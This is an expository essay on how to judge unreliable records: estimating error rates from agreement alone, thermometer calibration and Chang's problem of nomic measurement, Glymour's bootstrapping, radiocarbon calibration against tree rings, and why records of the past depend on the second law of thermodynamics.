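More agreement can even make things worse. Take an instrument with an even chance of being perfect, which gives positives 90% of the time if it is broken. The hypothesis starts at 0.5 and predicts two separate effects, each of which has a 30% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false. A positive reading for one effect raises the hypothesis to 0.56. A positive for the other lowers it to 0.53, because two unlikely effects in a row suggest that the instrument is broken. (The chance that it is perfect has dropped to about 0.05.)

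### Finding error rates when nobody knows the truth

In all these examples, the reader had to supply figures for the behavior of unreliable records. Statisticians can sometimes estimate these figures from the records themselves.

Suppose that three villagers, Ann, Ben and Cath, kept weather diaries for many years, and that no other record of the weather survives. Assume for now that each diarist was as accurate on wet days as on dry ones, and that their errors were independent. Convert each diarist's accuracy into a score, *u* = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that perfection scores 1 and coin-tossing scores 0. A little algebra shows that, for any two diarists:

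2 × (how often they agree) − 1 = (one score) × (the other score)

If Ann and Ben agree on 74% of days, Ann and Cath on 66%, and Ben and Cath on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives the square of Ann's score, which is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Ann's score is therefore 0.8, and her accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cath.

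We can also drop the assumption about wet and dry days. Each diarist then has two unknown rates, one for writing "rain" on wet days and one for writing it on dry days. With the proportion of wet days, that makes seven unknowns. The three diaries can show eight possible patterns of entries on a given day, and since the frequencies of these patterns must add up to 1, seven of them are free to vary. Seven frequencies are generally enough to fix seven unknowns. They aren't enough if, for instance, Cath chose her entries by tossing a coin, because then only two diaries contain any information about the weather.

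Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method in 1979 and applied it to five anaesthetists' gradings of the same 45 patients. The method starts with a guess about the true grades, such as the majority view, and uses it to estimate how often each doctor errs. It then uses those error rates to improve the estimated grades, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two tests can be enough if doctors use both on two groups where the disease is not equally common. That gives six free frequencies for six unknowns, provided that each test has the same error rates in both groups.

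This method differs from Roxanne's because it counts a record's disagreement with the others against that record's reliability, whereas she counted every reading as correct.

Even when the assumptions hold, the rates of agreement fit two solutions, because 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8. If all three scores are negative, Ann is right on 10% of days, Ben on 20% and Cath on 30%, and the diaries agree exactly as often as before. In this second solution, every day that seemed wet was dry. No number of diary entries can rule it out, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves every frequency unchanged. The reader has to assume that the diarists were generally better than chance.

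### If every record could fail together

The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. Suppose that Ben copied Ann's diary, that Ann was right on 70% of days, and that Cath, working alone, was right on 90%. Ann and Ben agree every day, and each agrees with Cath on 66% of days. The method then estimates Ann's and Ben's accuracy at 100% and Cath's at 66%, although Cath is the most accurate of the three. These estimates fit the data perfectly, because seven unknowns can usually be fitted to seven frequencies, but that leaves no data to check them against.

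A fourth diary would provide a check, because it raises the number of free frequencies to 15 but the number of unknowns only to nine, so copying between two diarists would normally show up as a poor fit. But if all four diarists stayed indoors and copied the same newspaper forecast, each making independent slips on 5% of days, the fit would be excellent and the method would give each diary an accuracy of 95%. If the forecast was right on only 60% of days, the diaries would be right on only 59%. The method measures how closely the records follow whatever they have in common, and the diaries can't show whether that was the weather. A reader with a rain gauge could calibrate the diaries against it, if the gauge didn't share the forecast's errors.

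Agreement among records makes independent errors less likely, but it doesn't distinguish reliable records from records that share an error. Suppose a reader of ten raffle notes has a credence of 0.5 that they are reliable, 0.4 that they are unreliable in independent ways, and 0.1 that they all contain the same mistake. If the notes match, the 0.4 falls almost to zero and the other two credences keep their ratio of five to one. The reader should then be 83% confident that the notes are reliable. The credence in a shared mistake also rises, from 10% to 17%, and a thousand more matching notes of the same kind wouldn't change it.

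However, a shared *cause* of failure need not produce a shared *error*. If an archive's roof leaks, the water may ruin every page inside, but it will blot each one differently. Two raffle notes ruined this way would still match only about one time in 100, so their agreement would be strong evidence that the roof had held, even though both notes depended on it.

The same could be true of the second law of thermodynamics. A notebook, a photograph and an engraved plate all depend on it. If a failure of the law would have scrambled them separately, they would almost certainly not match, so their agreement is good evidence that no such failure occurred. Mutual support between the law and the records could not provide this evidence on its own. But the agreement is evidence only against failures that would have made the records disagree. Physicists also discuss fluctuation hypotheses built to predict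 records that agree in every detail, and against those hypotheses the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

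## How do scientists test a record whose use presupposes a law?

Two thermometers of the same make can agree on every reading and both be wrong. This was a practical problem in the eighteenth century, because nobody knew which liquid, if any, expands evenly as it warms. Instrument makers marked the liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divided the tube between the marks into equal steps. Thermometers made this way must agree at the two marks but can differ between them. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

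To find out whether mercury expands evenly, we would have to compare its volume with the temperature, which requires a thermometer. In a 2004 book, the philosopher Hasok Chang called this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on the book, gives the general form. We infer a quantity X that we can't observe from a quantity Y that we can, using a law X = f(Y). To test the law, we would need values of both X and Y, but we can't get X without the law.

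In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to produce known temperatures without a thermometer by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. The mixture should be exactly halfway between the two temperatures. On De Luc's scale, water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so the mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Because mercury came closest, De Luc concluded that it was the best of these liquids for thermometers.

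But the figure of 40 is right only if warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that De Luc's mixtures were really warmer than 40, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. To decide between them, somebody would have needed a thermometer they could trust to measure how much heat water takes up at different temperatures. De Luc had avoided assuming a law about mercury only by assuming one about water that was no better established.

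### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, as they must if that type gives true temperatures. Chang calls this comparability. Mercury thermometers failed the test because the glass expands too, and different glasses expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers agreed much better. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

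Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, although he had just discredited mercury. Chang defends this because the tubes held very little air. If their volume was 1% of the bulb's, a one-degree error in the tubes' temperature would shift a reading near 300°C by only a few hundredths of a degree. Besides, Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, and using mercury did not guarantee that they would.

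The test assumes that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. Chang doubts that logic or experience could justify this principle. We hold on to it because we can't accept as real anything that violates it, though Chang allows that it might be false. Beyond this assumption, Regnault needed almost no theory of heat, whereas De Luc had needed a disputed one.

Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that Regnault showed the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals, but did not prove it correct. If air expanded a little more per degree when it was hot, all air thermometers would share the error and still agree. NYU notes that Regnault never established that air expands evenly. His test could rule out a type of thermometer, but couldn't prove that the remaining type was right. He was also lucky to get a clear result, since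 all the types might have failed, or several might have passed while disagreeing with each other.

### When an observation depends on the theory it tests

Franklin, Anderson and colleagues (1989), in *Can a Theory-Laden Observation Test the Theory*, recommend distinguishing the theory of the apparatus from the theory of what it is used to study. If the two are distinct, there is no circle. They aren't distinct when someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated, since the thermometer itself relies on mercury expanding. The remedy is to calibrate it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which measures the pressure of the gas and so doesn't depend on anything expanding.

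Even without that remedy, a mercury thermometer can be used to refute the hypothesis that all liquids expand when heated. Someone who puts the thermometer in ice-cold water and warms the water slowly will find that the water shrinks until it reaches about 4°C. The experimenter relies on mercury expanding when heated and finds that water doesn't always do so. The same thermometer would be useless for testing mercury, because its column would match its own scale however the mercury behaved.

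Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend raised the broader worry that no experiment may be able to decide between rival theories if they give different meanings to words like "mass". Allan Franklin answers with an experiment that both sides can describe in the same way. An experimenter releases a compressed spring between two balls and keeps the pair if they fly apart at equal speeds. She then fires one ball at the other, so that they collide without losing energy, and measures the angle between their paths after the collision. Newtonian mechanics predicts 90°. Relativity predicts a smaller angle, for example about 78° if the first ball was travelling at 87% of the speed of light and the two share the motion equally. A Newtonian and an Einsteinian will disagree about what the spring test showed about mass, but they can agree on the measured angle.

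The more serious danger is that a theory will shape an experiment so that contrary results never appear. In the early 1970s, physicists at Fermilab assumed that neutrinos always turn into charged particles such as muons when they interact, so they designed an experiment that would record a collision only if it produced a muon. In a "neutral current" event, the neutrino stays a neutrino and no muon appears, so the apparatus would have recorded none of these events. Theorists pointed out that a new theory predicted such events, and the team changed the design before running the experiment. It became one of the first experiments to find them.

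### Glymour's gas

Clark Glymour tried to say exactly what separates a good test of this kind from a bad one in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). He was responding to an older argument of Pierre Duhem's, that an experiment can only ever count against a whole group of hypotheses and never against one alone. Glymour thought we could do better by using some parts of a theory to calculate the quantities that appear in another part. On his account, which he called bootstrapping, data confirm a hypothesis relative to a theory if, roughly, they meet these conditions:

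- The data and the theory together yield a value for every quantity in the hypothesis.
- Those values fit the hypothesis.
- Some other possible data, put through the same calculation, would have yielded values that don't fit.

We can use a sample of gas sealed in a cylinder with a piston to test the hypothesis that PV = kT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the absolute temperature and k a constant for this sample. No instrument measures k directly, so we calculate it using the hypothesis itself. At 1 litre, 300 kelvin and 100 kilopascals, k is 100 × 1/300, or one third. Then we squeeze the gas to half a litre and heat it to 360 kelvin. With this value of k, the hypothesis implies a pressure of 240 kilopascals. If the gauge reads 240, the hypothesis has passed the test. If it reads 300, the second set of readings gives a k of about 0.42, which contradicts the first value.

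We assumed the law to calculate k, but the law could still have failed the test. Someone who calculates k from the first set of readings, and then uses only those readings to check that 100 × 1 equals one third of 300, hasn't tested the law, because any pressure would have passed. Roxanne makes the same mistake with the fuel gauge.

The two cases also differ in their likelihood ratios. Suppose that without the law, the second pressure was equally likely to be anything from 140 to 340. The chance that it would fall within 5 of the predicted 240 would then be 10/200, or 0.05. If the law is true, a good gauge is nearly certain to read within that range, so the likelihood ratio is about 20. For the person with one set of readings, the ratio is 1.

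A theory with several laws offers more ways to do this. We could use the gas law to measure temperature, then use those temperatures to test whether an iron rod lengthens in proportion to its heating. Glymour hoped that tracing these routes would show which parts of a theory a piece of evidence bears on. He may have hoped for too much. Critics found cases in which irrelevant evidence seemed to count, and Glymour revised the account. *The irrelevance of bootstrapping* (Christensen, 1990) argues that the revision fails completely, that any similar one would too, and that even drastic changes are unlikely to produce a satisfactory account of relevance. The third condition is still useful as a minimum that any test must meet.

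### Proper and improper bootstrapping

Douven and Kelp draw on this older discussion to argue against Weisberg's No Feedback principle. Scientists often use a theory to interpret data and then use the interpreted data to support the theory. Glymour's third condition allows this but rules out Roxanne's reasoning. The gas experiment is proper bootstrapping because a reading of 300 would have counted against the law. Roxanne's reasoning is improper because she will record a match wherever the needle points.

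No Feedback permits the gas experiment too, because the readings favor the law by 20 to 1 before anyone calculates k. Glymour's condition is easier to satisfy. Suppose Roxanne decides to call the gauge unreliable if its needle ever falls off. Her test could then produce a bad result, but ten mornings with the needle attached are still very poor evidence that "F" means full. For a test to provide good evidence, a bad result must have been a good deal more likely if the hypothesis was false, not merely possible.

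### Libby's assumption

Radiocarbon dating is the best-documented case of scientists correcting a record after the regularity it relied on turned out not to hold. Cosmic rays turn some of the nitrogen in the atmosphere into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that makes up about one carbon atom in a trillion. Plants take it in from the air until they die, and then half of what remains decays about every 5,730 years. As Norton explains in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, dating a piece of linen or wood requires knowing how much carbon-14 it contains now and how much it started with. A laboratory can measure the first amount. For the second, Willard Libby, who invented the method in the 1940s, assumed that the air had always contained about the same proportion of carbon-14.

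A beam that has lost half its carbon-14 would then be 5,730 years old. But if the air had 10% more carbon-14 when the tree was growing, a beam of that age would still have 55% of the standard amount today, and Libby's method would date it to about 4,940 years old, nearly 800 years too young. Other beams from the same tomb would share the error.

Libby and James Arnold tested radiocarbon dating on objects whose age they knew in other ways, such as wood from Egyptian tombs. They published the results in 1949 as a "Curve of Knowns", and with the coarse measurements of the time, the method seemed to work for the past 5,000 years. *Evolution of Radiocarbon Calibration* (Reimer, 2021) reports that in 1958 Hessel de Vries measured tree rings of known age and found that the carbon-14 in the air had varied by up to 1% over the previous 400 years, enough to shift a date by about 80 years. Two years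 later, laboratories in Cambridge, Copenhagen and Heidelberg measured 25 sequoia rings covering twelve centuries and found a variation of 1.5%.

Tree rings could expose the error because people date them by counting. A tree in a seasonal climate normally grows one ring a year, wide in good years and narrow in bad ones. Researchers match the pattern in a living tree to that in an old timber whose growth years overlap with it, then match that timber to an older one. This method requires no assumption about carbon-14. By 1970 Hans Suess had used bristlecone pines to extend the comparison back to 5400 BC.

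Suess's curve had many small wiggles that a lot of his colleagues didn't believe were real, and his claim to have drawn it with "cosmic schwung" added to their doubts. The statistician R. M. Clark concluded in 1975 that the data didn't justify the wiggles, and participants at a conference the following year couldn't agree on any curve. The wiggles gained support when Suess found the same ones in German oak, a different kind of tree on a different continent, and a laboratory in Groningen also found them in some of that oak. In 1980 Minze Stuiver and Paul Quay used tree rings to work out how fast carbon-14 must have been forming, and compared the result with historical sunspot counts and evidence about the Earth's magnetic field. Both the Sun and the magnetic field affect how many cosmic rays reach the atmosphere, which gave the wiggles a physical explanation.

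Ring counts can also be wrong. Researchers compared two long oak chronologies, from Hohenheim and Göttingen, and discovered that the published Hohenheim one was missing 41 years. They didn't need radiocarbon to find this mistake. A second weak section, found later, shifted the dates of the older trees by another 54 years.

### How large is the correction?

The current calibration curve for the Northern Hemisphere is IntCal20. Williams (2023), in *radiocarbon to calendar date conversion*, lists 75 points on it, including these, all in years before 1950:

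| Radiocarbon age | Calendar age | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2,944 | 2,967 | 23 |
| 4,911 | 5,526 | 615 |
| 8,898 | 10,113 | 1,215 |
| 16,579 | 20,118 | 3,539 |
| 20,004 | 24,052 | 4,048 |

Part of each correction is needed only because laboratories still calculate radiocarbon ages with an old half-life of 5,568 years. In the bottom row, this accounts for about 580 years. The other 3,470 years or so mean that the air 24,000 years ago had about 50% more carbon-14 than Libby assumed.

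Someone who dates a sample with the tree-ring part of the curve doesn't need to know the half-life. They look for rings of known date with the same proportion of carbon-14 as the sample. A ring and a sample that grew in the same year have been decaying for the same time, so if they started with the same proportion, they have the same proportion now, however fast carbon-14 decays. They do need to assume that two plants growing in the same year took in the same proportion of carbon-14, even if they grew far apart. This can be tested, and it is only roughly true. The Groningen laboratory found that trees from around the Northern Hemisphere gave similar values, but that Southern Hemisphere samples from about 1835 had 0.45% less. That difference makes the southern samples look about 36 years too old, and the Southern Hemisphere now has its own curve.

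### Beyond the oldest trees

Tree rings alone can support the curve for only about 13,900 years. For the rest of its 55,000 years, the researchers who maintain it must use other materials, each of which depends on something different.

At Lake Suigetsu in Japan, sediment settles in yearly layers that contain leaves and twigs. The leaves took their carbon directly from the air. To date them by counting the layers, researchers must assume that the count is correct and that each leaf sank soon after it grew.

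Scientists can date stalagmites and corals by the decay of uranium into thorium. Stalagmites and corals take in uranium as they form but hardly any thorium, so the amount of thorium shows their age. This assumes that the decay rates are known and that no uranium or thorium has since leaked in or out. Many old corals seem to violate the second assumption, probably because fresh water altered them when the sea level was lower. Measurements of old corals scattered so widely that the IntCal group dropped every coral older than 25,000 years.

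A further problem with stalagmites is that some of their carbon comes from ancient limestone with no carbon-14 left in it. This makes radiocarbon ages about 480 years too old for stalagmites from Hulu Cave in China. The researchers estimated this offset from the period when the stalagmites overlap with tree rings, and they assume that it fluctuated around a steady average for the 40,000 years before that. This is Libby's assumption applied to a cave. Stalagmites from the Bahamas provide some evidence for it, because their offset is at least three times as large and yet they give a similar curve over the period they cover. It would be a strange coincidence if the offsets in two such different caves had drifted in ways that kept the curves similar.

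However, not all the agreement among these materials is independent. The group that dates the Suigetsu layers now adjusts its count partly by matching the lake's carbon-14 to Hulu Cave's, so the two would tend to agree even if the original count was off. The IntCal group also checked its tree-ring data by building a trial curve from all the data and identifying the sets that differed most from it. Discarding sets because they disagree can make the rest look more reliable than they are. To guard against this, the group asked the laboratories that produced the outlying sets, which in most cases confirmed an unresolved problem with their measurements. Outsiders can also examine the data in the open database described in *Development of the Intcal Database* (2025).

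### The experimenters' regress

Radiocarbon researchers could check their method against Egyptian wood and tree rings. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that researchers at the frontier may have no such check. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars were ringing slightly as gravitational waves passed through them. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing. The waves may have been too weak to detect or absent, or the other bars may not have been good enough. To judge whether a detector was good, physicists had to know whether there were waves for it to find, and to know that they needed a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. It doesn't arise with a powerful laser, because everyone can see whether it burns a hole in concrete. In Weber's case, Collins thought, the experiments alone couldn't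 settle the dispute, and physicists ended it by social means, such as persuasion and judgments about who was competent.

Franklin replied in the 1990s that Weber's critics had good reasons that didn't depend on assuming the answer. They had fed pulses of known energy into their bars and shown that they could detect them. Weber had also reported that his bar and another group's had responded at the same moments. But he had confused two time zones and matched signals more than four hours apart, which showed that his method would find coincidences whether or not there were any waves.

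Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape from the pulses, so a bar that was good at detecting the pulses might miss the waves, and his own way of analyzing the data might do better. Collins emphasized this reply, and he was right that calibration always assumes that the test signal is enough like the real one. But the critics also analyzed their own data in Weber's way and still found nothing. Weber could still have been right, but he needed a new excuse for each check, and those excuses had little support besides the result he was defending.

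Collins's regress seems to be a real danger whenever people judge an instrument by whether it gives the answer they expect. A physicist who stops looking for mistakes as soon as the result matches the theory does this, perhaps without noticing. Many particle physicists now guard against it with blind analysis, deciding which data to keep and when to stop checking before they see the result. The three laboratories that dated the Shroud of Turin in the 1980s tried something similar. Each received a piece of the shroud and three other pieces of old cloth, but the attempt to disguise which was which failed. One of the other pieces came from a cope that historians date to 1290–1310. The laboratories agreed with each other and with the known dates of the other cloths, which is a good reason to believe their date of 1260–1390 for the shroud's flax. Norton points out that anyone who had doubted the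 cope's date could have used the same results to confirm it.

### Trading one assumption for another

In *Experimental Questions*, Franklin credits Ian Hacking's 1981 article on whether we see through a microscope with drawing philosophers' attention back to experiments. One of Hacking's examples was the small dark spots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets, which might have been an artifact of the instrument. But the spots also appear in the same places under a fluorescence microscope, which works by quite different physics. It would be very surprising if both instruments happened to produce the same false spots.

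The same reasoning justifies trust in calibrated radiocarbon dates without assuming that carbon-14 in the air was constant, but it does require assuming that trees grow one ring a year. Foresters can check that on trees whose planting dates they know, but then they are trusting the planting records. Each check replaces one assumption with another. This is an improvement when the new assumption is better supported, as with trees. It is often an improvement even when the new assumption isn't better supported, as long as it would fail in a different way. A bad ring count and a bad layer count would agree only if both were wrong by the same number of years.

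De Luc's mixtures show that replacing one assumption with another can achieve little when the new one is as doubtful as the old. Some assumptions are never replaced. Researchers have to assume that wood, mud and calcite have kept the arrangement they had thousands of years ago, and that the ink in the laboratory's notebooks has stayed as it was too. They can find out that a particular coral has changed by comparing it with a stalagmite that hasn't, but any material they use for comparison must itself have stayed unchanged.

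## Why do records of the past depend on the second law?

Something can stay unchanged for thousands of years without being a record of anything. If a beach had always had a line of foot-shaped hollows, the hollows would not be evidence that anyone had walked there.

Someone who finds footprints in the morning and concludes that a person has passed since high tide is assuming that the tide left the sand smooth. If the prints were there before the tide, they are not evidence that anyone has passed since. Similarly, a crater on the Moon is evidence of a meteorite only if the ground was once without it. This is reasonable to assume on the Moon's dark plains, because lava flooded the older surface and set fairly flat, so the craters there now must have formed afterwards.

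### From smooth sand to the beginning of the universe

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach connected records with entropy in *The Direction of Time* (1956). He described the world as full of systems that separate from their surroundings for a while, such as a beach between tides. Once separated, their entropy rises in the same direction of time as the universe's. A footprint is a more orderly arrangement of sand than the beach would produce on its own, so something from outside must have acted on the beach earlier. This account works for footprints, but it ties records too closely to order, since a bombed street is an excellent record of an explosion even though it is much less orderly than it was before.

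David Albert's *Time and Chance* (2000) drops the requirement of order. In one of his examples, we know only how a billiard ball is rolling now. If we ignore friction, mechanics implies that it was rolling the same way ten seconds ago. If we also know that it was at rest ten seconds ago, we can infer that something hit it in between, without knowing where any other ball is. Albert calls this inference "from two times to a third which lies in between them" (quoted in Stradis 2024, *Present Records of the Past Hypothesis*). The known earlier state, such as the ball at rest or the smooth sand, is the *ready state*.

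A Polaroid of the smooth sand could be evidence that the ready state obtained, but the Polaroid is also a record and needs a ready state of its own. Its ready state is paper that was blank when it went into the camera. Evidence that the paper was blank would need a still earlier ready state, and so on. Albert thinks this regress ends only at the beginning of the universe, in what he calls the "mother of all ready states". The Past Hypothesis is the posit that this initial state had very low entropy.

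Albert suggests that natural selection and everyday experience have adapted animals to what usually happens in a universe that began this way, so people can interpret a footprint without thinking about the Big Bang. Similarly, a bee that treats a scent as a sign of a flower relies on such a pattern without knowing where it came from. *A Non Idealised Account of Records* calls Albert's theory by far the most detailed and successful of the many that philosophers have proposed, but it offers an alternative.

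Wolpert and Kipper are sympathetic to Albert's theory but find a gap in it. Albert and his collaborator Barry Loewer illustrate the theory with systems whose entropy is rising, such as a half-melted block of ice. Yet we also know far more about the weather five weeks ago than five weeks from now, and the weather's entropy isn't rising. The Earth takes in energy from the Sun and radiates waste heat, so its entropy stays roughly level. This difference in our knowledge must therefore come from how we make records rather than from what the records are about.

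### Three types of memory system

Wolpert and Kipper begin with probabilities rather than entropy. If M is the present state of a memory system, and W is the state of the world outside it at some other time, the mutual information between them is:

I(W; M) = H(W) − H(W | M)

H(W) is the uncertainty about W, and H(W | M) is what remains of it for someone who knows M. The uncertainty about a fair coin toss is one bit. Suppose that someone crosses the beach on half of all mornings, so that before looking at the sand we have one bit of uncertainty about whether anyone came. How much the sand can tell us depends on its state at dawn:

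| Sand at dawn | Chance that someone came, if we see prints | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always smooth | 1 | 1 bit |
| Already has prints half the time | 2/3 | 0.31 bits |
| Always has prints | 1/2 | 0 bits |

A memory may work only in some circumstances. A beach that a hundred people have churned up, for example, tells us little about any one of them. Wolpert and Kipper therefore use *restricted* mutual information, which they calculate only over cases that meet a stated condition. Their three types differ in what that condition concerns:

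- **Type-1.** The condition concerns only the present state of the memory.
- **Type-2.** The condition concerns the present state of the world outside the memory.
- **Type-3.** The condition again concerns only the memory's present state, but this state also makes it very likely that the memory was in a known ready state earlier.

Every Type-3 memory is therefore also Type-1. Footprints, craters and photographic film are examples of both, and Wolpert and Kipper know of no accurate real-world Type-1 memory that isn't Type-3. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* uses the names "computer-type" for Type-2 and "photograph-type" for Type-3.

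A simple example of a computer-type memory is a pair of cells whose contents a program swaps every second. If the left cell now holds a 7, anyone who knows the program can infer that the right cell held a 7 one second ago and will hold a 7 one second from now. The inference requires knowing the program, because the 7 alone is no evidence about the right cell at other times. It works equally well for the past and the future, and it doesn't use the second law.

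The disadvantage of computer-type prediction is that we have to know about everything that might interfere. Climate predictions and weather forecasts are both of this type. Weather forecasts take enormous calculations and become unreliable after about a week, whereas a villager with a pencil can make a record of today's weather that lasts for centuries.

Last night's photographs of the planets record only where the planets were. An astronomer can use them to calculate where the planets will be next year, so such records can seem to be about the future.

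### How the sand gets its ready state

Nobody has to have seen the smooth sand. Wolpert and Kipper's definition of a photograph-type memory involves three times, which for the beach are before the last high tide, just after it, and now. It has four conditions:

1. If the sand was smooth just after the tide, and is now smooth except perhaps for one clear line of prints, its present pattern carries a lot of information about who was around.
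2. Given the present pattern, the sand was almost certainly in a state before the tide that waves could smooth. (It didn't have a pit tens of metres deep, for instance.)
3. Given such a state before the tide, and the present pattern, the sand was almost certainly smooth just after it.
4. For someone who knows the present pattern and knows that the sand was smooth after the tide, the state before the tide adds nothing.

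Suppose that the probability in condition 2 is 0.99 and the probability in condition 3 is 0.98. The present pattern then makes it at least 0.99 × 0.98, or 97%, likely that the sand was smooth after the tide. Wolpert and Kipper prove the general result, which is that the present pattern supports nearly the same conclusions by itself as it would together with a direct observation of the smooth sand:

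P(W | pattern now) ≈ P(W | pattern now, smooth after the tide)

This stops Albert's regress at the last high tide instead of the Big Bang. It relies on the regularity that tides smooth sand, which people learned from experience they now have to remember.

Records depend on the second law because of condition 3. Yesterday the sand could have had any of an immense number of patterns, and the tide would have turned any of them into the same one. An isolated system that obeys the laws of mechanics can't turn two different exact states into the same later state. If it did, running the motion backwards would have to lead to both, and the laws allow only one. So the differences between yesterday's patterns can't vanish. They pass into the motions of water and sand grains, where nobody can read them.

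The entropy of the surface pattern falls here, because many possibilities have become one. The entropy of the waves must rise by at least as much, and in practice rises by more, since breaking waves turn orderly motion into heat. The laws of mechanics also allow the reverse, in which scattered heat gathers into waves that carve yesterday's prints back into smooth sand, but under the second law this almost never happens. A photograph-type memory of the *future* would need an equally strange process, one that reliably led from many different later patterns back to a single earlier one. Wolpert and Kipper can't think of a mechanism for this, but they admit they haven't proved it impossible.

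The ready state doesn't need to have low entropy, as long as some process brought the medium into a predictable kind of state. A flash drive wiped to all zeros has the lowest possible entropy. But if we enter a cave and find that some of the stones on the floor spell "Help!", the ready state is a random scatter of fallen stones, which has high entropy. We infer that a person moved them because stones that fall from a roof don't land in the shape of words.

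Notebooks, photographs and data drives all fit this definition. Wolpert and Kipper think that human memory probably does too, because, like external records, it concerns only the past and is often very detailed. The case for memory is weaker than the case for film, because scientists don't know enough about how the brain stores information. Wolpert and colleagues concede that they have no idea how the second law makes human memory accurate, and simply believe that it must.

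### Rovelli's balls and pendulums

In *Memory and entropy*, Rovelli (2020) looks for what natural traces have in common. He imagines heavy balls flying around a room where pendulums hang from the ceiling. Friction keeps the pendulums nearly at rest, but occasionally a ball hits one, which swings widely for a while and then settles. Anyone who sees a pendulum swinging widely can infer that a ball hit it recently, but can't infer which pendulum a ball will hit next.

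Three conditions are enough to produce such traces:

- The two systems interact rarely, so they take a long time to reach a common temperature.
- One system started out hotter than the other. ("Temperature" here means average energy of motion, so the balls are hot and the pendulums cold.)
- The colder system settles slowly enough for the trace to last.

The Moon satisfies all three conditions. Meteorites seldom hit any particular spot, they arrive with far more kinetic energy than the rocks on the ground have, and rock keeps its shape for billions of years. On a beach, wind and waves destroy the trace within hours. In the room, friction both erases each trace and returns the pendulum to its ready state for the next one.

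If the balls and pendulums had the same temperature, a pendulum would be as likely to give energy to a ball as to receive it, and a wide swing would not indicate a past collision. When they differ, a transfer of energy ΔE from the hot system at temperature Tₑ to the cold one at Tₘ eventually raises entropy by about:

ΔS ≈ ΔE/Tₘ − ΔE/Tₑ

Rovelli argues that the information in a trace must come from somewhere, and that this rise in entropy is the only available source. He concludes that the traces can hold at most ΔS/k of information, where k is Boltzmann's constant. One joule passing from 600 kelvin to 300 kelvin would allow up to about 1.7 × 10²⁰ bits, far more than any diary contains. With equal temperatures the limit is zero. For a memory with heat capacity C in a very large environment, the limit works out as:

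I < C(Tₑ − Tₘ)² / (kTₑTₘ) × (1 − e^(−τₘ/τₑₘ))

Here τₘ is the time the memory takes to settle, and τₑₘ is the time the memory and its environment take to reach a common temperature. A memory that settles quickly compared with τₑₘ can hold only a little information at once.

Rovelli states the result more strongly in his *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), writing that measurements "can only happen in an entropy gradient". The pendulum example doesn't show that a gradient is necessary. The earlier paper presents its conditions as sufficient for traces that nobody planted on purpose, and leaves open whether something could be a record without meeting them.

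### How strict is the dependence?

Wolpert and colleagues say that the second law is "perhaps the only way" for us to conclude that any scientific record is reliable. The "perhaps" matters because their evidence is only that every photograph-type memory they know of uses the law. Computer-type memories can carry information about the past without using the law, but they need either detailed knowledge of their surroundings or careful engineering to isolate them, so they could hardly replace notebooks and fossils.

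A record needs the second law to hold only in a limited region and over a limited period. The footprint requires entropy to have risen in the beach and the sea since before the last high tide, but it doesn't depend on how entropy changed in another galaxy, or on the same beach in the Bronze Age.

In an appendix, Wolpert and colleagues take this further. The second law applies to isolated systems, but a memory has to be open to the outside world to record anything. An open system's entropy can move in the opposite direction from the universe's, as it does in living things. So even if the universe had higher entropy in the past, a notebook might have had lower entropy then, and its contents might be reliable.

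This is possible, but it seems less reassuring on inspection. According to the appendix, reliability needs exactly this fall in the memory's own entropy towards the past. Wolpert and Kipper's cave is a counterexample, because the scattered stones had more entropy than the message. On their account, the entropy that has to rise during resetting is the *joint* entropy of the memory and whatever resets it. So while the universe's entropy fell overall, entropy would have had to rise in a region containing both the beach and the sea. Wolpert and colleagues say that such exceptions would be as common in our past as in our future, but they don't say how common.

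*On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* (2013), by Leonard Mlodinow and Todd Brun, requires, among other things, that a memory still work after small disturbances to its microscopic parts. Wolpert and Kipper raise a related objection, that one of the paper's conditions makes memories depend on the second law by definition, which leaves out computers. Defining memory this way can't show that no other kind of record exists.

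Some philosophers doubt that entropy explains records at all. Earman (1974), in *An Attempt to Add a Little Direction*, raised a difficulty for an earlier entropy-based theory. Even if we know that the sand was smooth, we need background knowledge about what usually makes such prints to conclude that they came from a person and not from an alien spaceship with foot-shaped landing gear. Wolpert and Kipper accept this, since their probabilities assume that meddling aliens are unlikely. Earman's example shows that a record requires more than a ready state, but it doesn't show that a record could exist without one.

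Stradis also points out that a ready state can be more recent than the recorded event. An astronomer can load a blank plate tonight and photograph a star that exploded thousands of years ago, because the plate only has to be blank before the light arrives. If Stradis is right, Albert's regress needn't run back to ever earlier times, and we can have ordinary records of the early universe, such as images of very distant galaxies.

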